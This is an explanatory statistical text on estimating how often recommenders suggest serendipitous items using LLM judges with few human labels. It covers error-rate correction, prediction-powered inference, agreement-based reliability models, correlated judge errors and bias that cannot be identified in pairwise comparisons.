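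Pooling can distort this comparison too, from the other side, if the judge averages several models' scores, as Kang and colleagues' best one did. Suppose five strangers' predictions each correlate with users' answers at 0.20 and with each other at 0.30. Their average would correlate with users' answers at

$$\frac{0.20 \times \sqrt{5}}{\sqrt{1 + 4 \times 0.30}} \approx 0.30$$

An averaged judge that scored 0.25 would do better than each stranger alone but worse than the five strangers combined. The fair baseline for a judge that combines three models is a group of three strangers.

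Guerdan and colleagues' approach doesn't need a second person, because one user can mark every score she would consider right. Someone who knew a film's director but had never heard of the film may find both a 3 and a 4 reasonable. If she marks both, a judge that answers 4 is correct, but if the survey recorded only her 3, that answer would count as a one-point error.

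## Estimating and correcting a judge's errors with few human labels

A researcher can estimate what share of a recommender's suggestions are serendipitous by knowing how often the judge makes each kind of error, even though nobody can tell which individual verdicts are wrong without users' answers.

### Correcting for known error rates

Suppose 12.9% of a recommender's films are serendipitous, as in the film survey under Tokutake and Okamoto's yes/no rule. A judge answers "yes" to 80% of these films (its hit rate) and to 10% of the others (its false-positive rate). The share of "yes" answers is then

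$$0.129 \times 0.80 + 0.871 \times 0.10 \approx 0.190$$

The judge reports 19%, about half as much again as the true figure, because its 10% error rate applies to a much larger group of films. In general, if $\theta$ is the true share, $s$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the reported share is $q = s\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, this is (0.190 − 0.10) / 0.70, or 12.9%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests.

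The correction is sensitive to errors in the rates. If the researcher puts the false-positive rate at 12% instead of 10%, the corrected figure falls to 10.3%. A weak judge makes the correction much more sensitive, because the formula divides by the gap between the hit rate and the false-positive rate. The best judge in Tokutake and Okamoto's test had a hit rate of about 23% and a false-positive rate of about 17%. With a gap of 0.06, an error of one percentage point in the share of "yes" answers would move the corrected figure by about 17 points.

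Measuring the two rates also takes human labels, and the researcher could have used those labels to estimate the share directly. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compare the two uses. If the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the number of labels needed for direct checking divided by the number needed for the correction is

$$\eta = \frac{\theta(1-\theta)(s-f)^2}{\left[\theta\sqrt{s(1-s)} + (1-\theta)\sqrt{f(1-f)}\right]^2}$$

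The judge saves labels only if $\eta$ is above 1. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, which gave 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Only 6 of the 56 pairs saved labels on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and none did on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but its $\eta$ was 0.25, so the correction would have needed four times as many labels as direct checking. Approving every answer would have been almost as accurate, because GPT-5.5 answered 81% of the questions correctly.

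For the serendipity judge with rates of 80% and 10%, $\eta$ is 0.56, so even this fairly good judge would require 1.8 labels for every one needed without it. However, this comparison assumes that the labels are used only to estimate the judge's error rates. If people label a random sample of the films, their answers also provide a direct estimate of how common serendipity is, which it would be wasteful to ignore.

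### Error rates that differ between systems

Researchers often measure a judge's error rates on one system and reuse them for others. If the rates are the same for every system, the judge's uncorrected figures rank the systems correctly, because a system with a larger share of outputs that deserve a "yes" always receives more "yes" answers. The correction then changes the estimated shares but not their order. If the rates differ between systems, the ranking can be wrong both before and after the correction.

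Imagine that recommender B specialises in obscure films, and that the judge often mistakes these for welcome surprises:

| | Recommender A | Recommender B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of serendipitous films | 12.9% | 10.0% |
| Judge's hit rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's false-positive rate | 10% | 20% |
| Share the judge reports | 19.0% | 26.0% |
| Share after correction with A's rates | 12.9% | 22.9% |

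B is the worse recommender, but it comes out far ahead. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the size of this error. If the true rates for the new system are $s'$ and $f'$, the corrected share is off by

$$\frac{\theta(s'-s) + (1-\theta)(f'-f)}{s-f}$$

For B, this is 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.70, or 12.9 percentage points. The order of two systems reverses when their errors differ by more than the true gap between them.

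Ameur and colleagues simulated four AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) and a judge whose accuracy depended on the kind of run it was grading. Even with the judge's exact average error rates, the correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. They designed the simulation to show this problem, but they also cite an analysis of real web agents that suggests it occurs in practice. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of the successes among the shortest runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

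Measuring the error rates separately for each kind of run solves the problem in principle, but it requires many labels. With 48 kinds of run and 600 labels, only 21% of a new agent's runs were of a kind with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, this rose to only 80%. For serendipity, the available labels match the intended use even less well. The film survey covers little-known films that users had already watched and liked, so error rates measured on it may not apply to a new recommender's films, let alone to books or cosmetics.

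If a judge marks systems' answers against its own and the systems are more accurate than it is, its error rates must differ between systems. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Model A answers those 80 correctly and five more, and model B answers the same 80 and fifteen more. On the other 20 questions, the judge marks a model wrong when it is right and right when it is wrong. It therefore gives A 95 points and B 85, but their true scores are 85 and 95. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that such a judge ranks models in exactly the reverse order whenever the questions have two possible answers and every model gets right everything the judge does.

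### Prediction-powered inference

The safer approach is to collect a few labels for each system under test. Prediction-powered inference does this in three steps:

1. The judge labels all the recommendations.
2. People label a small random sample of them.
3. The researcher calculates the average difference between the human labels and the judge's labels in the sample, and adds it to the judge's overall average.

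As a formula, with $j$ for the judge's labels and $h$ for the human ones, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} j_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(h_k - j_k)$$

where the first sum covers the $N$ recommendations that only the judge labelled, and the second covers the $n$ that people labelled too.

For example, a judge rates 19% of 10,000 recommended films as serendipitous. The researcher shows another 200, chosen at random, to the users they were meant for. The users find 28 of these serendipitous (14%), while the judge rates 42 of them as serendipitous (21%). The judge's rate is therefore 7 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 films is 19% − 7% = 12%.

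This estimate is right on average over many samples, however bad the judge is. The researcher doesn't need to know the hit rate or assume that the judge treats all systems alike. But the estimate isn't always more precise than the users' 14% alone. With the error rates from the first example, both have a standard error of about 2.4 points.

A weighted version does better:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{all}} - \bar j_{\text{sample}})$$

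Here $\bar h$ is the average human label, and the bracket compares the judge's average on the 10,000 films with its average on the sample. The judge said "yes" more often on the sample (21%) than on the 10,000 films (19%), which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many serendipitous films by chance. With the best weight $\lambda$, about 0.5 in this example, the formula therefore lowers the users' 14% to 13%, and the standard error falls to 1.9 points. Without the judge, reaching that precision would take about 308 labels instead of 200.

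So the same judge that wasted labels in Choi and colleagues' comparison now saves about a third of them. Their result shows a problem with one way of using a judge, not that judges rarely save labels. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the best weight from the same small sample, which reduces the gain.

#### How much a serendipity judge could save

With the best weight and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the variance of the estimate shrinks by a factor of $1 - r^2$, where $r$ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. If the correlation were 0.9, 200 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts would give as precise an estimate as about 1,050 human labels alone. The best serendipity judge so far, an average of three models, had a correlation of 0.215 with users' answers, which would make 200 labels only as precise as about 210 without the judge. Current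 evidence therefore gives little reason to expect that a judge would save more than a negligible number of labels when estimating a recommender's average serendipity.

The sample also has to be random. If the users who answer the survey are easier to please than those who ignore it, the estimate will be too high, because the correction removes the judge's errors but not the survey's. It also does not remove errors that come from disputed human labels.

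Adding labels until the result looks clear is also risky. Ameur and colleagues ran simulations that recalculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every new item. The interval contained the true value at every check in only 54% of the runs. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5% of the runs, but it was wider.

#### Other ways to use a small sample

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Its method jointly estimates the judge's hit rate, the judge's false-positive rate and the true share from all the human and judge labels. With few human labels, these estimates can be implausible, so the method restricts both rates to ranges that are likely given the labelled sample. For instance, if the sample contains only 26 serendipitous films and the judge identifies 21 of them, the hit rate is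 probably about 70% to 90%.

A narrower range reduces random error, but one that is too narrow may exclude the true rate and bias the result. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that also groups the items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. A researcher cannot tell from the data alone whether the chosen range has introduced a bias.

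A simpler option is to use a model's scores only to decide which items people should label. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's confidence, drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and used the benchmark's answer key in place of human labels. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a plain random sample of the same size. For this to work, the confidence figures only had to separate answers that were more often right from those that were more often wrong, even if the figures themselves were inaccurate.

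### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, methods of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed, even with infinitely many verdicts from the judge.

A small example shows where the limit comes from. A model and a judge each answer 90 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and the judge marks the model by comparing their answers. The judge gives ten wrong marks, one for each question it got wrong. In the best case, all ten fall on questions the model got right, so the judge still catches all ten of the model's mistakes. It then flags twenty answers as wrong, but only half of them are. The squared correlation between its marks and the truth is 4/9, so the human labels are as informative as 1 / (1 − 4/9) = 1.8 times as many labels without the judge. As both become more accurate, this best-case factor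 approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

The proof assumes that the true score and the judge's mark can each only be right or wrong, that people label a random sample, and that the method gives the right answer on average. Dorner and colleagues prove only a somewhat weaker version for judges that give graded scores. The theorem doesn't cover methods that tolerate some bias, such as that of Shen and colleagues. In experiments on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, using a judge rarely cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

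The theorem does not apply directly to serendipity, because a recommender doesn't answer questions that the judge could answer better or worse than it does. But the number of labels a judge saves still depends on its correlation with users' answers, which would have to be about 0.71 to halve the number of labels needed.

### Inferring reliability from agreement between judges

With no human labels, a researcher can still compare several judges with each other, using a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed in 1979. The model assumes that each item has an unobserved true label, that each judge has its own error rates, and that the judges' errors are independent given the true label.

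Suppose for simplicity that each judge is equally accurate on "yes" and "no" items, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the accuracies of two judges. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is $A_{12} = a_1a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$. This can be rewritten as

$$2A_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

With three judges there are three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If judges 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the films, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then

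$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24} = 0.64$$

Judge 1 is therefore right 90% of the time, and the other equations give 80% for judge 2 and 70% for judge 3. Assuming the judges are better than chance, the researcher has found their accuracy without any true labels.

The full model allows different error rates for "yes" and "no" items. Two judges are then too few, because their votes give only three independent figures for five unknowns. Three judges give seven figures for seven unknowns. A program starts with a guess at the labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates each judge's error rates against it. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving reliable judges more weight, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

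#### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared bias

The calculation fails if the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose a recommender suggests 100 films, of which 40 are unusual. Three judges all treat "unusual" as if it meant "serendipitous". Each answers "yes" to 90% of the unusual films and 10% of the familiar ones, with independent slips. In the first column below, users welcome all 40 unusual films, and in the second they welcome only 20:

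| | Users welcome 40 | Users welcome 20 |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" answers per judge | 42 | 42 |
| Serendipitous films inferred from the votes | 40 | 40 |
| Serendipitous films according to users | 40 | 20 |
| Accuracy of each judge inferred from the votes | 90% | 90% |
| Actual accuracy of each judge | 90% | 74% |

The votes are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only the votes can distinguish the cases. Adding more films, or more judges with the same habit, would not help. Testing whether the judges' errors are correlated would not help either, because the votes perfectly fit the assumption of independent errors when the hidden label is "unusual" instead of "serendipitous".

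Disagreement is more informative, because when two judges give conflicting yes/no answers, one of them must be wrong. The same is true of a single judge's two answers when it reverses its own verdict. In Tokutake and Okamoto's test, GPT-3.5 called 11% of the films serendipitous when it saw only titles, and GPT-4 called 93% serendipitous. The two models must have disagreed on at least 82% of the films, so at least one model was wrong on at least 41% of the films.

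In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) turns this logic into an alarm that sounds only if no possible set of true labels would make all the judges good enough. As he points out, the alarm does not identify which judge is at fault, and the judges may still be wrong when it stays off. His worked example, which uses 25 chatbot comparisons graded by GPT-4 and a group of people, is mistaken. He concludes that GPT-4 and the group cannot both be right more than half the time on each of the three possible verdicts, but the published counts allow this, for instance if the true verdicts were 4 wins for the first chatbot, 16 for the second and 5 ties.

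### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how far models' errors depart from independence. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

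Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for the usual advice to build a panel from the best models of several developers. Some of the overlap may come from the questions, because some wrong answers seem plausible to anyone and some answer keys are faulty, but shared errors make a panel less reliable whatever their cause.

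Kim and colleagues also studied a more subjective task, in which 20 models rated how well applicants' CVs fitted a job. The difference between a model's rating and a human rating had a correlation of about 0.65 between pairs of models. This probably overstates how much the models' own errors overlap, because both models in a pair are compared with the same human rating. If that rating is too low, both models seem too generous.

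Correlated errors limit the value of averaging. If the errors of $K$ judges have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair has a correlation of $r$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (K-1)r}{K}$$

With a correlation of 0.6, three judges reduce the variance by 27%, and even infinitely many would reduce it by only 40%.

### Allowing for dependent judges

Ignoring dependence can also give the wrong answer on single items. Suppose judges A and B are closely related, always give the same verdict, and are right 70% of the time. Judge C is unrelated to them and right 80% of the time. A and B say "yes, this film is serendipitous", and C says "no". If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a method that treats all three judges as independent counts the shared verdict of A and B twice and gives "yes" a probability of 58%. The correct probability is 37%, because B's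 verdict adds no information to A's.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, address this with a type of model that physicists developed for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. For each true label, the probability of a set of votes $v_1, \dots, v_K$, each 0 or 1, is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\sum_j b_j v_j + \sum_{j<k} w_{jk} v_j v_k\Big)$$

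$b_j$ describes how readily judge $j$ votes "yes", and $w_{jk}$ is positive if judges $j$ and $k$ tend to vote "yes" together. In the most flexible version, both parameters can depend on the true label. The method learns both parameters from the votes alone.

The table shows how often each method recovered the reference label from the votes of six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

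| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is correct | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Gains of 7 or 8 percentage points without any labels are large. The method learned from between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items per task, and the judges were clearly not all making the same mistakes. Balasubramanian and colleagues' proofs cover the ideal version of the rule, in which all the parameters are known. They have not proved that the practical procedure finds those parameters, and they recommend checking the result on a small labelled set. In the example with unusual films, an Ising model would do no better than the older method because there is no leftover correlation for it to model.

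Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, deals with judges of uneven reliability when there are few items. On a five-point scale, Dawid and Skene's model has to estimate 20 numbers per judge, because it treats the scores as unrelated categories. AGORA uses the fact that a 4 lies between a 3 and a 5, and needs only five. It describes each judge by

$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha\theta - \beta_k)}}$$

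where $\theta$ is the item's hidden quality, $\alpha$ shows how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality, and the thresholds $\beta_k$ show how strict the judge is. A judge that scores at random gets an $\alpha$ near 0 and has almost no influence. AGORA also uses an item's scores on one quality, such as coherence, to improve the estimate for a related one.

Ahn tested AGORA on summaries, dialogue and translations, with many random panels of five judges. With 50 items at a time, AGORA's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.545 for summaries, compared with 0.518 for the plain average and 0.514 for Dawid and Skene's model. With all the items, its lead over the plain average ranged from 0.005 for translations to 0.026 for dialogue. AGORA was more accurate than the average in nearly every panel, but the gains are small, so the plain average remains a reasonable choice when the judges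 are similarly good. The method still assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and Ahn warns that it inherits any bias all the judges share.

Even bad judges can be useful when labels are available. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes/no questions is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because researchers can reverse its verdicts. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that combining all the judges and then adjusting their joint confidence with labelled data usually worked better than keeping only the most accurate few. On one benchmark, the typical probability given to the correct answer rose from about 98.7% with the best five judges to 99.4% with all 174. Li used half of each benchmark for the adjustment. In this case that was more than 900 labels, far more than most researchers could collect for serendipity.

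### Why more items do not remove bias from a ranking

Random errors largely averaged out when judges ranked search systems at TREC, but errors that favour one system remain. If a judge's score for each recommendation is the true value plus a bias $b$ for that system plus random noise, the difference between the average scores of systems A and B is

$$(\theta_A - \theta_B) + (b_A - b_B) + \text{noise}$$

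Only the noise shrinks as the number of items grows, and the biases cancel only if they are equal.

Suppose A is truly better by 0.05 points, the judge's bias favours B by 0.10 points, and the noise on each item has a standard deviation of 1. With 100 recommendations per system, the judge wrongly ranks B first 64% of the time. With 1,000 it does so 87% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost always does. More data therefore makes the researcher more confident in the wrong conclusion. Adding judges has the same effect if they share the bias.

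#### Separating bias from quality in comparisons

Some researchers try to estimate the bias from the judge's own comparisons and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why this fails. In the usual model, which resembles the Elo system, the probability that the judge prefers film A to film B depends on

$$\theta_A - \theta_B + c\,(x_A - x_B)$$

where $\theta$ is a film's quality, $x$ is 1 for obscure films and 0 for others, and $c$ is the judge's bias towards obscure films. If one adds a point to the quality of every obscure film and subtracts a point from $c$, the expression does not change. The comparisons therefore fit equally well whether obscure films are better or the judge merely favours them. In 48 sets of real comparisons, increasing the number of comparisons 26-fold provided no information about which was true. A preference for whichever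 film comes first is different, because the researcher can show the same pair in both orders.

Software that reports a "debiased" score anyway relies on an assumption, usually that quality is unrelated to the feature being corrected for. Xu and colleagues designed a test to satisfy this assumption, with wordy answers no better than short ones, and the correction helped five cheap judges find many more of the best answers. It did not help the strongest models, which did not have this bias. The correction did harm when quality and the feature were closely enough related. This is a serious risk for serendipity, because obscure films are less expected on average, so correcting for obscurity would remove part of what the judge is supposed to measure.

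Xu and colleagues propose two solutions. One is to test the correction on a few items with trusted labels and use it only if it improves agreement with them. With ten or more such items, no harmful correction passed this test in 6,000 trials, but the trials overlap so much that the true rate of harmful corrections passing could be as high as 6%. The other is to show the judge two versions of the same item, such as a short and a long description of one film. The film's quality is the same in both, so any systematic preference must be bias. This method can detect bias about the length or style of a description, but not about a film's obscurity, because nobody can make a film famous while leaving everything else about it unchanged. To find out whether a judge overrates obscure films, a researcher has to ask users who were recommended such films.
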